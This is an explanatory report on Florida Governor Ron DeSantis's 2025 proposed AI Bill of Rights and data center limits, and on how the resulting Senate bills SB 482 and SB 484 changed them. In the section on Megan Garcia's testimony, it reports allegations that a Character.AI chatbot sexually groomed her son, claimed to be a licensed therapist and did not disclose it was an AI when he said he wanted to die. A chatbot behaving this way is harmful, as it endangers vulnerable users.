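# Ron DeSantis's Proposed Florida "AI Bill of Rights" of December 2025

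## What DeSantis announced and how he argued for it

On 4 December 2025, Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, held a press conference in The Villages, a large retirement community, and announced two proposals for the 2026 legislative session. One was an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights", which contained consumer protections on subjects including chatbots, personal data and insurance claims. The other would limit hyperscale data centers, the very large facilities where companies train and run AI systems. A reduced version of the data center proposal became law in May 2026. The AI bill passed the state Senate twice but died both times in the House of Representatives, whose Speaker opposed it (The Daily Signal, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*).

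Neither proposal was yet a bill. A Florida governor can propose legislation, campaign for it, and sign or veto it once passed, but only legislators can file and pass bills. DeSantis acknowledged this at the event. CBS News' *DeSantis working on AI legislation* reports that he described the package as legislative proposals and mentioned talks with Senate President Ben Albritton, a number of senators and some House members. He named no sponsor. The 60-day regular session ran from 13 January to 13 March 2026, so his allies had less than six weeks before it opened to turn a list of aims into bill text.

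Congress and the White House were meanwhile considering whether to block states from regulating AI. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from legislating on a subject altogether, which is called preemption. Earlier in 2025, the US House had passed a version of President Trump's tax and spending bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it. In late November the idea returned, through both the annual defense bill and a possible executive order. Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, objected in a letter that this was an attempt to "quietly jam through" something Congress had already rejected. The draft order relied on lawsuits against state laws and on withholding federal funds, according to LexisNexis' *Trump's One National Rule for AI & More* (2025). Two days before DeSantis spoke, House Majority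 Leader Steve Scalise said that the defense bill would not include the moratorium, as the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal as Trump warns states* reported. Trump signed the executive order a week after DeSantis's press conference.

DeSantis told his audience that a ten-year moratorium would be an overreach and might be unconstitutional, according to Florida Phoenix's *'Age of darkness and deceit'* (2025). He went beyond defending the states' right to legislate and said they had a responsibility to keep AI from hurting children, families, businesses and older people, as Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis proposes Florida AI bill of rights* reported. This argument is about who should regulate, and it doesn't support any particular rule. But much of the consumer list depended on it, since a moratorium like the one the House had passed could have voided those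 rules before anyone enforced them.

### From the September speech to the December list

DeSantis had been working toward the proposal since at least the summer. In Jacksonville, he said it was one thing for technology to enhance the human experience and another to supplant it, according to Florida Politics. He promised a "coherent approach" but didn't say what it would include. In late July, he told reporters in Panama City to expect strong policies within a few months.

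DeSantis introduced the name on 5 September at the State Freedom Caucus Summit, a gathering of conservative state legislators. NTD's *DeSantis Announces 'Individual Bill of Rights' to Protect Floridians From AI* (2025) reported that he promised an "artificial intelligence individual bill of rights" and repeated the contrast he had drawn in Jacksonville, welcoming technologies that "enhance the human experience" but not those that would "supplant" it. He said he wanted "We the People" to govern him, not a few Silicon Valley oligarchs. That remark partly explains the title. An American bill of rights normally restrains the government, but almost everything on the December list restrains private companies. The title makes more sense if those companies were acquiring power comparable to a government's, as DeSantis evidently thought they were.

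NTD reported that the September speech covered deepfake pornography (realistic fake images or video of real people), the protection of children and the federal moratorium. Data centers came up later. *DeSantis Cautions Against Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Jobs* (2025), in The Floridian, reports that by November he was asking why Florida would subsidize something that might cause its residents problems. He was not proposing that people avoid AI altogether, since he mentioned on the same occasion that his wife and children had used it to make up songs and that he had used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to find a football game.

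### The fourteen items

The governor's office issued the list in writing on the day of the event, in the Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025). The AI Bill of Rights had nine items. It would:

- re-enact Florida's existing protections against deepfakes and explicit material, including material that depicts minors;
- bar state and local agencies from using DeepSeek, a Chinese company's chatbot, or any other AI tool created in China;
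- forbid the use of a person's name, image or likeness by AI without consent, with a link to harm or to the sale of a product;
- require a notice to consumers when they are dealing with an AI, such as a company's chatbot;
- prohibit "licensed" therapy or mental health counseling through AI, with a possible extension to AI that imitates other licensed professionals;
- let parents read a child's conversations with a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), set the times when the child can use it, and receive an alert if the child shows concerning behavior;
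- keep the data that people enter into AI systems secure and private;
- stop companies from selling or sharing personal identifying information with third parties, along the lines of current privacy law;
- stop insurers from adjusting or denying a claim on the word of an AI alone, and let the state's insurance regulator inspect the models they use.

The data center proposal had five. It would:

- prohibit electric, gas and water utilities from charging residents more to support hyperscale data centers;
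- rule out taxpayer subsidies for large technology companies;
- allow local governments to prohibit the construction of data centers;
- prevent uses of water that harm the public;
- keep data centers out of the hands of foreign principals and off agricultural land and land with a greenbelt exemption (a property tax break for farmland), require setbacks and planted buffers, and have the state transportation department review noise.

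Several reporters treated both groups as a single "AI bill of rights", but the governor's office, and later the Senate, kept them separate. DeSantis also went slightly beyond the written list when he spoke. Florida Phoenix's summary of the press conference includes a requirement that attorneys certify whether they used AI to write legal briefs, which is not among the fourteen items.

### His case for the package

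Bloomberg Law's *Florida's DeSantis Proposes New AI Safeguards on Privacy, Minors* (2025) quotes DeSantis arguing against a view he attributed to unnamed others, that the right policy is to "just give Big Tech whatever they want" and subsidize it. Few supporters of the moratorium would have described their position this way. Trump, for example, had argued at an AI summit in July that companies need one federal standard because otherwise three or four states can hold up everyone.

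DeSantis answered by pointing to the companies' motives. He said they had invested billions of dollars in data centers and were now racing to make money from them. News 6's *'AI slop'* (2025), the fullest report of the press conference, describes him arguing that they are driven by profit and not by the safety of Florida families. A profit motive is a reason to doubt that companies will fix harms unprompted, but it doesn't show that their products are harmful. He needed examples to show that.

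DeSantis also responded to the usual argument for leaving AI companies alone, which is that the United States is in a race with China. He said he would be fine with a project to achieve military superiority, like the Manhattan Project, if someone explained how it would work. But he said that producing chatbots and "AI slop" (low-grade machine-made content) would not beat China, and that China does not let its own children suffer the harms that American children do. He saw the real contest as one between AI companies and consumers. His argument has some force against anyone who cites national security to defend a companion app for teenagers. It is weaker as a general reply because the same kinds of models and the same data centers can serve both consumers and defense agencies, so limits on data centers affect both.

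DeSantis warned that AI "could set off an age of darkness and deceit" if nobody addressed it in an intelligent and proper way, a phrase reported by both Florida Phoenix and Central Florida Public Media. One form of deceit he warned about was advertisements that put invented words into politicians' mouths (Costeines, 2025, *DeSantis Announces Plan for Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights*). In a recent example noted by CBS News, a federal jury in Miami had days earlier ordered a blogger to pay the rapper Megan Thee Stallion $75,000 in a defamation suit that involved an AI-generated pornographic video and a new Florida law on manipulated images. DeSantis did not say what the darkness would consist of. The danger he described here came from people misusing a powerful tool. He said AI might help cure cancer and hoped it would, but he expected human nature to supply "huge temptations" to use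 it badly.

He returned to the contrast between enhancing and supplanting when he discussed work that he thought a person should answer for. He said an insurer could use software, but a person had to review a claim and stand by the decision to grant or deny it. He said a lawyer who filed a brief full of cases that an AI had made up was committing malpractice, and he suggested disbarment. Society could not turn everything over to machines, he said, and assume that it would all work out. This principle is clear when applied to therapists and claims adjusters, but it does not help decide whether a company may sell a customer's data or who should pay for a new power line. It covers only two or three of the fourteen items.

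On data centers, DeSantis argued that residents should not pay for the industry's growth. A data center needs a great deal of power from a grid that has little to spare, he said, so everyone else's electric bill goes up. He asked whether anyone in the room would volunteer to pay more so that a hyperscale data center could be built in the middle of The Villages, and remarked that he saw no hands. *DeSantis calls for restricting data centers* (Aton, 2025) summarized the bargain he described as costlier electricity, scarcer water and a worse quality of life in exchange for products that are intrusive, unsafe for children or likely to put people out of work. Florida Phoenix cited estimates from the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, a nonprofit, that a medium-sized data center uses up to 110 million gallons of water a year and a large one up to 1.8 billion.

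His evidence on electricity bills was national. He said that many people had seen increases and that the United States was short of grid capacity, but conceded that hardly anyone had been talking about data centers six months before. His argument for Florida was therefore preventive. Other states weighed the tradeoff differently, and many were competing for the same investment, according to Insurance Journal's *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on 'Real Perils' of AI, Data Centers* (2026). Still, his argument about electricity bills had the most appeal outside Florida. In January 2026 Trump himself said that technology companies must pay for their data centers' electricity, and DeSantis publicly praised him for it.

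### Megan Garcia's testimony

Megan Garcia, a mother from Orlando, spoke at the press conference. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, at 14, after a long relationship with a chatbot he had named after a *Game of Thrones* character. He used Character.AI, a service on which users talk with customizable AI characters. Garcia said she had since read hundreds of messages between her son and the service's chatbots, and that they showed the sexual grooming of a child. She said the chatbot had encouraged him for months to "come home" to it in a fictional world, and that his last exchanges were with it and not with his parents. She argued that an adult who behaved this way would be in jail, and that there should be criminal responsibility in this case too.

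In her account, a child talked to a machine for months. The proposed parental controls would let parents read the conversations, limit the hours and receive alerts, and each of these powers addresses part of what she described. Costeines compared the plan to HB 3, an existing Florida law restricting children's access to social media, which a federal court had recently allowed the state to enforce while litigation continued.

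Garcia gave more details at a second event with DeSantis on 15 December. According to Pineapple Report's *DeSantis warns of dangers of AI*, she said that the chatbot claimed to be a licensed therapist, and that when her son told it he wanted to die, it neither told him it was an AI nor sent him to a human. These details support two more items in the proposal, the ban on AI therapy and the notice requirement, although a notice written with company chatbots in mind might do little for a boy who had set up the character himself.

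Garcia's evidence has limits. Her family was suing Character.AI, so these were one side's allegations in an open case, and a single death can show that a harm is possible but not how often it happens. Nobody can know whether an alert would have saved her son, Sewell. The list also left out part of what she asked for, since none of the nine consumer items mentions criminal liability. Sewell's case has no bearing on Chinese software in government offices, insurance claims, the sale of personal data, the commercial use of someone's likeness, or any of the five data center items, so someone Garcia had persuaded would still have needed separate reasons to vote for most of the package. DeSantis nevertheless presented the consumer and data center items together, asking the audience about both the chatbots Sewell had used and their own utility bills.

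### What the list leaves out

None of the fourteen items deals with testing, developing or releasing the most capable AI models. The insurance item comes closest to creating an inspection power, but the regulator would only examine insurers' models for unfair trade practices. At the event, DeSantis spoke of larger dangers in general terms. He warned of an age of darkness and deceit and the folly of handing everything to machines, and said the technology was advancing faster than government could respond.

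The proposal also includes nothing on jobs, which is odder because DeSantis talked about them. He told the audience that AI could make workers more productive in valuable ways, but that some people saw it simply as a way to employ fewer of them. Earlier in the year he had vetoed a bill requiring a report on how AI and automation were affecting Florida's workforce. Florida Politics reported his reason, which was that the findings would probably be obsolete by the time the report came out. That is a fair concern given how quickly AI changes, but it left him warning about job losses with no measure to address them and no study under way.

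DeSantis told the room that few people would object to his proposals, apart from perhaps a handful of companies. But House Speaker Daniel Perez, a fellow Republican, had already set aside the following week for House panels to look into AI, and had warned in an 18 November memo that "short-term legislative choices can have serious long-term consequences". The Senate moved first, when Tom Leek, a Republican from Ormond Beach, filed the consumer half of the plan as Senate Bill 482 on 22 December, according to Jax Today's *AI 'Bill of Rights' proposed in Florida Senate* (2025).

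## Rules for chatbots, personal data and likeness

Senate Bill 482 took its name from a list of rights near the start of its text. The Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), as Leek filed it, listed nine, including the rights to use AI to improve one's life, supervise one's children's use of it, know whether one is talking to a person or a machine, and sue people who use AI to defame. In February 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee replaced the filed bill with a rewritten version, called a committee substitute, that added three more. These would let residents block three uses made without written consent: a companion chatbot playing a copyrighted character, a companion chatbot playing a living person, and any generative AI using a copyrighted character.

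None of the twelve rights gives anyone a new legal claim. The list ends with a clause under which residents may exercise these rights "in accordance with existing law" and the list may not be read as creating "new or independent rights or entitlements". Martinez's *Mind the Gap*, a comment for the University of Miami's law review, describes the bill as seeking to define rights that extend beyond traditional data privacy. That description fits the subjects on the list, but the clause removes most of the list's legal effect. A parent who objected to a chatbot playing a television character, as the one Sewell Setzer used did, could have stopped it only if copyright law already let her, and that law gives the power to the copyright owner. The list also includes a right to know whether AI companies are collecting personal or biometric data, but no later section requires a company to tell anyone.

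Those later sections contain the binding rules, which place duties on companies and set penalties. In the version that the Florida Senate passed on 4 March and published under the same title, the rules would have taken effect on 1 July 2026.

### A 15-year-old with a companion chatbot

Leek's bill kept all the parental controls that DeSantis had promised and added a consent requirement. Companion chatbot services would have had to prevent anyone aged 17 or younger from having an account unless a parent or guardian agreed.

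If the girl's mother agreed, the company would have had to give her copies of every past and present conversation on request. She could also have limited the girl's daily use of the service, chosen the days and hours she could use it, and blocked her contact with other users. The company would have had to alert the mother promptly if the girl told the chatbot that she wanted or intended to harm herself or someone else. The governor's list had used the looser phrase "concerning behavior", which could cover anything from truancy to an eating disorder. The narrower requirement leaves out a lot, but a company can at least build software to detect such statements. The parent's power to read conversations is much broader and has no exception for a teenager who confides in the chatbot about the parent who will receive the copies.

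Under the Florida bill, a child would have seen a notice at the start of each conversation, and at least once an hour, reminding her to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. California requires a similar reminder every three hours, according to the Florida Senate committee staff's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026). California also makes companies refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The Florida bill has no equivalent and relies on parents to act on the alert they receive. It does require "reasonable measures" to keep chatbots from producing material harmful to minors, but Florida law defines such material as sexual, so a chatbot that encouraged a child to hurt herself, with no sexual content, would not have breached that clause.

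If a parent refused consent, the minor's account would have had to close. A company that classed the account holder as a minor when targeting content or advertising would have had to terminate the account after giving the holder 90 days to dispute the decision. The minor could also have asked the company to close the account, which it would have had to do within five business days. A parent who had consented could later have made the same request, and the company would have had ten days to comply. After closing the account, the company would have had to delete all the personal information it held about it, unless another law required it to keep some.

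The bill does not require companies to check anyone's age, so a 15-year-old who entered a false birth date might have avoided these rules until the company's own advertising data indicated that she was a minor. The penalties apply only to knowing or reckless violations, so a company she had deceived would probably have owed nothing.

The attorney general's Department of Legal Affairs could have sought up to $50,000 for each violation that did qualify, compared with the $10,000 that Florida's general consumer protection statute allows for a willful violation. A court could have added punitive damages against a company with a consistent pattern of such conduct. The company would also have been liable to the girl for up to $10,000, plus legal costs, if someone sued on her behalf within a year of learning of the violation. The department asked for $987,062 to hire four attorneys and two financial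 investigators for the work, which suggests that it expected to bring cases.

The February rewrite made enforcement more lenient. The department could have given a company 45 days to correct a violation, and could not have sued if the company did so to its satisfaction. In deciding whether to offer this period, the department could have considered the number of violations and the risk to the public. It could not have offered the period to a company that had knowingly disregarded a child's age, but it could have offered it to one that had knowingly withheld alerts from parents. A child's own claim for damages had no such grace period. Companies could also have supported their case by showing that their controls matched the "National Institute of Standards and Technology AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 42001", a phrase that runs together two separate standards.

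### From "large language model" to "companion chatbot"

The parental controls announced by the Florida Governor's Office applied to any "large language model". Taken literally, that covers both ChatGPT helping with homework and a simulated girlfriend. The filed bill replaced that term with "companion chatbot", meaning an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, "including by" showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. The word "including" makes those features examples of how a system might qualify.

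In February the committee turned the examples into conditions. A companion chatbot now had to be capable of meeting social needs by remembering earlier sessions and preferences to keep the user engaged, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue personalized to the user. The text joins these conditions with "and", so a company could argue that the law does not cover a product that lacks even one of them.

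General-purpose assistants are hard to classify. Many remember past sessions and hold long personalized conversations, but whether one asks unprompted questions about feelings depends on the product, its settings and what the user has been talking about. A company could also train its assistant to ask fewer of these questions. That might be good if they are what draws children in, but it could also leave a lonely teenager with an assistant that does everything else a companion does and has none of the parental controls.

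From the start, the bill excluded chatbots used only for customer service, smart speakers that form no lasting relationship with the user, and video game characters that stick to the game and avoid subjects such as mental health and self-harm. The committee extended the video game exclusion to theme parks, which Florida law defines as complexes of at least 25 acres with a million visitors a year. It also excluded AI tools that schools use for teaching, and wrote separate rules for them that DeSantis had not announced. Schools would have had to notify parents and let them opt out, and parents could have obtained access to their child's account activity. Before sixth grade, students could have used the tools only under school staff supervision, for translation, or because of a disability.

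### The free speech objection

Requiring a parent's permission before a teenager talks to a chatbot raises a First Amendment question, and Florida was already in court over a similar law. HB 3, the state's 2024 social media law, bars children under 14 from holding accounts on platforms with features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and requires parental consent for 14- and 15-year-olds. Leek's bill closely follows HB 3, including the 90-day dispute period, the five- and ten-day deadlines, the $50,000 penalty and the $10,000 in damages.

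Two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and NetChoice, sued to block HB 3 in October 2024. The main objection to such laws is that minors have free speech rights too. Florida Senate staff acknowledged the problem in their analysis of SB 482, citing court decisions that a state's power to help enforce a parent's prohibition does not let it stop children from hearing or saying anything until a parent agrees. Filters and parental controls let a child speak unless a parent objects, but a consent rule prevents a child from speaking at all if the parent is indifferent or absent. NetChoice also argues that such laws force people to hand over personal data to reach lawful speech, and that hackers and predators could obtain that data.

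The state responds that HB 3 regulates the design of platforms rather than their content. Courts presume that a law aimed at the content of speech is unconstitutional, but a content-neutral law can survive if it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

In June 2025, federal district judge Mark Walker sided with the trade groups and issued a preliminary injunction blocking enforcement of HB 3. The 11th Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended his order on 25 November by two votes to one. In *Restricting Minors’ Access to Social Media*, Calvert (2026) treats that ruling as evidence of a deeper split among judges over the First Amendment. The majority stressed that HB 3 targets functions the state considers addictive and has no exemptions based on a platform's content, such as news or sports (11th Circuit, 2025). Judge Robin Rosenbaum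 dissented, writing that, online, the law "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all" (MediaPost, *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*). The same day, Attorney General James Uthmeier announced that the state would enforce the law (CBS News, *Florida can temporarily enforce law preventing children from accessing some social media*).

On 14 October 2026 a unanimous panel of the same court threw out the injunction altogether, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that HB 3 applies "wholly without regard to the topics discussed", and that Truth Social, Trump's platform, was as likely to be affected as Instagram. A day later the court let Georgia enforce its own age verification law for social media, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check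 Law*. NetChoice said it was considering its options. Florida can now enforce HB 3, although the ruling concerned a preliminary order and did not end the case.

These rulings would have helped SB 482, but less than its supporters might hope. The appeals court had counted the absence of content-based exemptions in HB 3's favor, whereas SB 482's exclusion for video games and theme parks depends on content, since a character that discusses mental health loses it. The February definition has a similar weakness because its test of "emotion-based questions" depends on what a chatbot says as well as how it works. The consent rule also covers 16- and 17-year-olds, whom HB 3 does not restrict. However, SB 482 bans no age group outright and does not require age checks, so the complaint about collecting everyone's data has less force against it.

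### Notices for everyone, and the missing therapy ban

The bill would have given adults much less protection than minors. It did, however, extend the notice that DeSantis wanted for company chatbots to any "bot", defined as an automated online application whose actions or posts are mostly not those of a human being. Operators would have had to tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least once an hour during it, that they were not talking to a person. This requirement would have applied even to customer service assistants, which the companion chatbot rules do not cover.

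The filed version required a pop-up message, which is impractical on a telephone call. The committee allowed other prominent notices, added a rule for devices without screens, and exempted bots that only a business's own employees use. Violations could have cost $50,000 each here as well, with the same optional 45 days to correct them, and the department would not have had to show that the operator acted knowingly or recklessly. The disclosure requirement was fairly conventional, since Colorado, Maine, Texas and Utah had already passed laws requiring some disclosures to consumers who interact with AI.

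Neither the bill that Leek filed nor the one the Senate passed included the proposed ban on "licensed" AI therapy or the idea of extending it to other professions. When the bill passed, Senate President Ben Albritton said that it was neither fair nor moral for a computer to advise someone seeking mental health treatment, and that this is "a job people do for people", according to the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet the bill would have let a computer give that advice as long as it disclosed every hour that it was a computer. Such a notice would contradict a chatbot that pretends to be a human therapist, but it would not stop one that admits to being software from claiming professional expertise, or assure the user that the advice is good.

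### Personal data

DeSantis proposed limiting the sale and sharing of personal data. The bill barred any "artificial intelligence technology company" from selling or disclosing users' personal information unless it was deidentified, meaning that nobody could reasonably link it to an identifiable person or that person's device. The version that passed also allowed disclosures that federal law specifically authorizes.

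The bill left out most of DeSantis's separate request that companies keep users' data secure. It would have required a company holding deidentified data to keep it deidentified, guard against accidental release and bind any recipient by contract to do the same. But it set no general security standard for users' conversations, and it would not have stopped a company from keeping an adult's chats indefinitely or training new models on them.

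DeSantis had said the data rules should mirror current law, presumably the Florida Digital Bill of Rights. He had proposed that law in February 2023 as a protection against "Big Tech" (Florida Governor's Office, *Governor Ron DeSantis Introduces Groundbreaking Legislation to Protect the Digital Rights*, 2023). SB 482 copies its definition of deidentified data and its rules for handling such data almost word for word, but the two differ greatly in whom they cover. The 2023 law's main duties fall on companies with more than $1 billion in global annual revenue that also earn at least half of it from online advertising, run a smart speaker service, or operate an app store with at least 250,000 programs. A company that earns its money from chatbot subscriptions would usually fall outside that law, whatever its size.

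SB 482 has no revenue threshold. Its definition covers any business that develops AI, collects data for AI products, or "implements artificial intelligence technology". A hotel with an AI booking assistant would qualify, and so might a dentist whose scheduling software uses AI. The bill is also stricter than the 2023 law, which lets consumers opt out of the sale of their data. SB 482 would have banned both sale and disclosure, even with the customer's consent. It doesn't define "personal information" or limit the ban to what people type into a chatbot. On a literal reading, an online shop that used AI could not have given a customer's address to a delivery firm. Legislators can't have intended that, and the department might have fixed it through rules or by choosing which cases to bring. Still, each violation would have carried a penalty of up to $50,000, even if the company didn't know it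 was breaking the law, so a small business would have had good reason to worry about how the department read the text.

### Likeness, deepfakes and political advertisements

Florida already required consent before anyone could use another person's likeness to sell something. Section 540.08 of the Florida Statutes covers the use of a person's name, portrait, photograph "or other likeness" in advertising and commerce, and its protection lasts for 40 years after death. The person, or certain relatives after the person's death, can ask a court to stop the use and award damages, including a reasonable royalty. SB 482 would have added a similar rule for likenesses created with generative AI.

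A court might well have applied the old wording to an AI-generated face anyway, since it is hard to see what else "other likeness" would mean. The new clause is therefore more a clarification than a new protection. It mainly stops a company from arguing that a synthetic image falls outside the statute because no camera took it, which would be of some help to an actor or singer facing a well-funded defendant.

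DeSantis had wanted to tie the ban to harm or to the sale of a product, but the bill covered only commercial use. Making a humiliating fake video of a classmate and posting it for free would not have violated this section, though other laws might have applied. The committee also removed language from the filed version that would have bound government bodies as well as private companies.

News organizations already had an exception for genuine reports of legitimate public interest that do not use the likeness for advertising. In February the committee added another for AI-generated likenesses, provided that the report clearly acknowledges doubt about the material's authenticity. The new exception suits a broadcaster showing a suspected deepfake of a politician while warning viewers that it may be fake. It fits less well when the broadcaster knows the video is fake, though the older exception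 would probably cover that case.

The bill mentions deepfakes and explicit material only in its list of rights, which includes protection from crimes that involve altering images into sexual ones or child pornography. It does not re-enact or strengthen Florida's existing laws on the subject, which would have stayed in force without that line. DeSantis told his audience that the legislation would "fortify" those protections, according to Costeines.

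The governor's list noted that the law already dealt with political advertisements, and SB 482 lists only a right to know whether AI helped to create one. The 2024 law behind that right requires a disclaimer only when generative AI content appears to show a real person doing something that never happened, and when its maker intended to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. The disclaimer must be in 12-point bold type in print and last at least three seconds when spoken in audio, and the Florida Elections Commission can generally fine violators up to $2,500 per count. A campaign that uses AI to write its script or add a sunset behind its own candidate does not have to disclose it. SB 482 would not have changed that, because the bill's list of rights creates no new ones.

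## Limits on Chinese-made AI, insurers and data centers

The remaining items on DeSantis's lists restrict government agencies, insurers, utilities and data center developers. Leek's bill included an altered version of the item on Chinese AI and left out the one on insurance. The data center items went into Senate Bill 484, sponsored by Bryan Avila, a Republican from Miami Springs.

### Chinese-made AI in government offices

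DeSantis had proposed banning the use of Chinese-created tools. SB 482 instead regulated government contracts, with restrictions that depended on who sold a tool rather than who created it. The bill extended a 2023 law that forbids Florida government bodies from signing contracts that would give certain foreign-linked companies access to personal identifying information. That law covers seven "foreign countries of concern": China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, and Syria. Violators face civil penalties and can lose eligibility for contracts and licenses for up to five years.

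From 1 July 2026, SB 482 would have applied a similar ban to every government contract for AI, including those that involved no personal data. According to Florida Senate staff, the ban would have covered any company that was owned or controlled through a controlling interest by the government of one of the seven countries, was organized under the laws of one of those countries, or had its principal place of business there. Before an agency could accept a bid or sign a new contract, a company representative would have had to swear, under penalty of perjury, that none of these conditions applied. Agencies could not have renewed existing contracts with banned companies. The ban also covered AI sold as part of a larger product.

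DeepSeek, as a Chinese company, would have failed the bill's tests. But suppose a county hires a Texas firm to summarize its meeting records, and the firm runs a freely downloadable Chinese model on its own servers in Dallas. The firm would pass every test, so it could truthfully sign the affidavit, and the county would be using the kind of tool that DeSantis had said he would ban. A private Chinese developer might also have qualified through a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware and run from California, because the tests do not cover private parent companies. And a rule about bids and renewals would do little to stop a clerk from opening a free Chinese chatbot in a browser.

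Despite this gap, the contract rule largely serves the purpose the Florida Governor's Office gave for the ban, which was to protect American data. If the model runs in Dallas, the county's records need never leave the country. The rule does much less about political slant or hidden security flaws, which stay with a model wherever it runs. A full ban would be harder to enforce, since a vendor can modify a Chinese model and sell it under another name. Still, the affidavit didn't require vendors to name the models their products use, though it could have.

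The contracting rule failed with the rest of SB 482. The 2023 law remains in force, so a Florida agency still can't sign a contract that gives a Chinese AI company access to residents' personal information.

### Insurance claims

DeSantis's insurance proposal would have barred insurers from using AI as the "sole determination" on a claim and required them to explain how they used it.

The word "sole" could allow an employee to click through 300 computer-generated denials in a morning, since she would arguably have made each decision jointly with the software. At the press conference, DeSantis described a stricter standard, in which a person reviews the claim and stands by the result. To require that, a bill would have to define a review, for example by making the employee read the file and giving her the authority to overrule the software. An insurer could reasonably object that this would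 slow small, uncontested payments, since the announced wording covers adjusting claims as well as denying them. Limiting the requirement to denials and reduced payments would address most of that objection.

DeSantis also proposed letting the state regulator inspect insurers' models, which might have achieved more than human review. If software wrongly denies claims on older houses more often than on newer ones, an employee who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice, but a regulator with access to thousands of decisions could.

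SB 482 included neither requirement. One possible reason is that the bill relied on the attorney general for enforcement, and Florida's general consumer protection statute largely exempts businesses that the insurance regulator oversees. A rule on claims would fit better in the state's insurance code.

### How a data center can raise other people's bills

The Florida Public Service Commission sets rates for the state's four investor-owned electric companies, which include Florida Power & Light and Duke Energy Florida. These companies must provide adequate service. In return, according to Florida Senate staff, the commission must let them recover what they honestly and prudently spend on it, and they are entitled to a reasonable return on their investment. So when a utility builds a power plant for one very large customer, the commission has to decide who pays for it.

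In a hypothetical case, a utility with a million ordinary customers builds a power plant and lines for one data center, at a cost of $60 million a year including the utility's return. If the data center pays $45 million a year at standard rates, the other customers make up the remaining $15 million, or $15 each. If the data center closes after five years, the plant is still there, and the other customers could owe up to $60 each per year until the utility finds another buyer for the power. But if the data center pays $70 million a year, the extra $10 million helps pay for the existing grid, and the other customers save $10 each per year.

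A data center can raise or lower its neighbors' bills, depending on the rates it pays and how long it is committed to paying them. The evidence from other states is mixed. Avila told a Senate committee that ratepayers in Virginia had seen "dramatic increases". E&E News' *Duke points to Virginia, Georgia to defend proposed data center rates* reports that Duke told regulators that parts of Virginia and Georgia with huge new data centers had seen no spike in residential rates. Duke was seeking approval for its own rates, and its claim covers only parts of Virginia, so rates could have risen elsewhere in the state. Senate staff concluded that data centers may have raised prices in the short term and that the longer-term effect is still debated.

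The staff also listed Florida among the places where electricity is still comparatively abundant, which is hard to reconcile with DeSantis's warning that the grid has little power to spare. But abundant power attracts developers, and a single 100-megawatt data center can use as much electricity as 75,000 homes.

### What became of the announced limits

The final text of SB 484, the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), covers about half of what DeSantis had announced.

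| Announced limit | SB 484 as enacted |
|---|---|
| No higher electric, gas or water charges for residents | Very large customers of investor-owned electric companies must pay their own full cost of service |
| No taxpayer subsidies | Nothing |
| Local power to prohibit data centers | Keeps existing local planning and zoning powers |
| No water use that harms the public | Extra permit rules for large data centers |
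| No data centers run by foreign principals | Investor-owned electric companies may not knowingly supply very large customers tied to the seven countries |
| None on farmland or greenbelt land | Nothing |
| Setbacks and planted buffers | Nothing |
| State noise reviews | Nothing |

The electricity rules apply to any "large load customer", meaning one that expects peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at a single site. Companies that share a site count as one customer, and customers may not split a connection to stay below the threshold. A company's separate sites are counted individually, so a company with three 45-megawatt data centers in different towns would be exempt. Senate staff put the lower end of the hyperscale range at 40 to 100 megawatts, so the threshold should cover most of the facilities DeSantis had in mind. The rules also cover other electricity users of that size, such as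 steel mills. They don't apply to municipal utilities or rural cooperatives, so those utilities' customers don't get this protection.

Each large load customer must pay for the new lines and power plants it requires, and other customers may not bear the risk that it fails to pay. The act lists terms the commission may approve, including minimum charges that apply even if the customer uses no power, long contracts with exit fees, and financial guarantees. In the invented example, a higher minimum charge could close the $15 million gap, and an exit fee or a guarantee could cover the loss if the data center shut down.

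The act gives local governments less power than DeSantis's announcement implied. Under it, they "shall maintain" the planning powers "granted by law", so they gain no explicit right to prohibit data centers. Other state laws that restrict local zoning would presumably still apply. The act closes one possible loophole by barring large load customers from counting as electric substations, a label that could have affected local approval, as The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026) notes.

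The act restates three tests that every applicant for a water use permit already had to meet: the use must be reasonable and beneficial, must not interfere with existing legal uses, and must be consistent with the public interest. The new requirements are mostly procedural. A large data center can get a permit only after a hearing and only if it complies with local zoning. It must use reclaimed water if a supply is available at its boundary and feasible to use. A center that requests at least 100,000 gallons a day must also account for all its water and submit a conservation plan.

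That threshold may exempt some very large projects. In April 2026 the Fort Meade City Commission approved an agreement for a 4.4-million-square-foot data center on a former phosphate mine. The project is expected to use up to 50,000 gallons a day, according to WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026), so it would not have to submit the plan. Florida's commerce secretary, Alex Kelly, called the project "fundamentally flawed".

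The foreign ownership rule cuts off electricity to companies that one of the seven governments owns or controls, and it presumes control at 25 percent of votes or profits. It also covers companies based in those countries and their subsidiaries, so it is stricter than the contracting rule in SB 482. But it does not stop anyone from building a data center, and a data center that draws less than 50 megawatts or buys its power from a city utility would be unaffected.

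The act requires a study of large data centers in place of several of the missing limits. The legislature's research office must commission independent researchers to examine the centers' effects on tax revenue, land, water, electricity rates and public health, and to recommend where to put the centers and how to reduce their harm. The study is due by 1 July 2027, after DeSantis leaves office.

### The House rewrite and the signing

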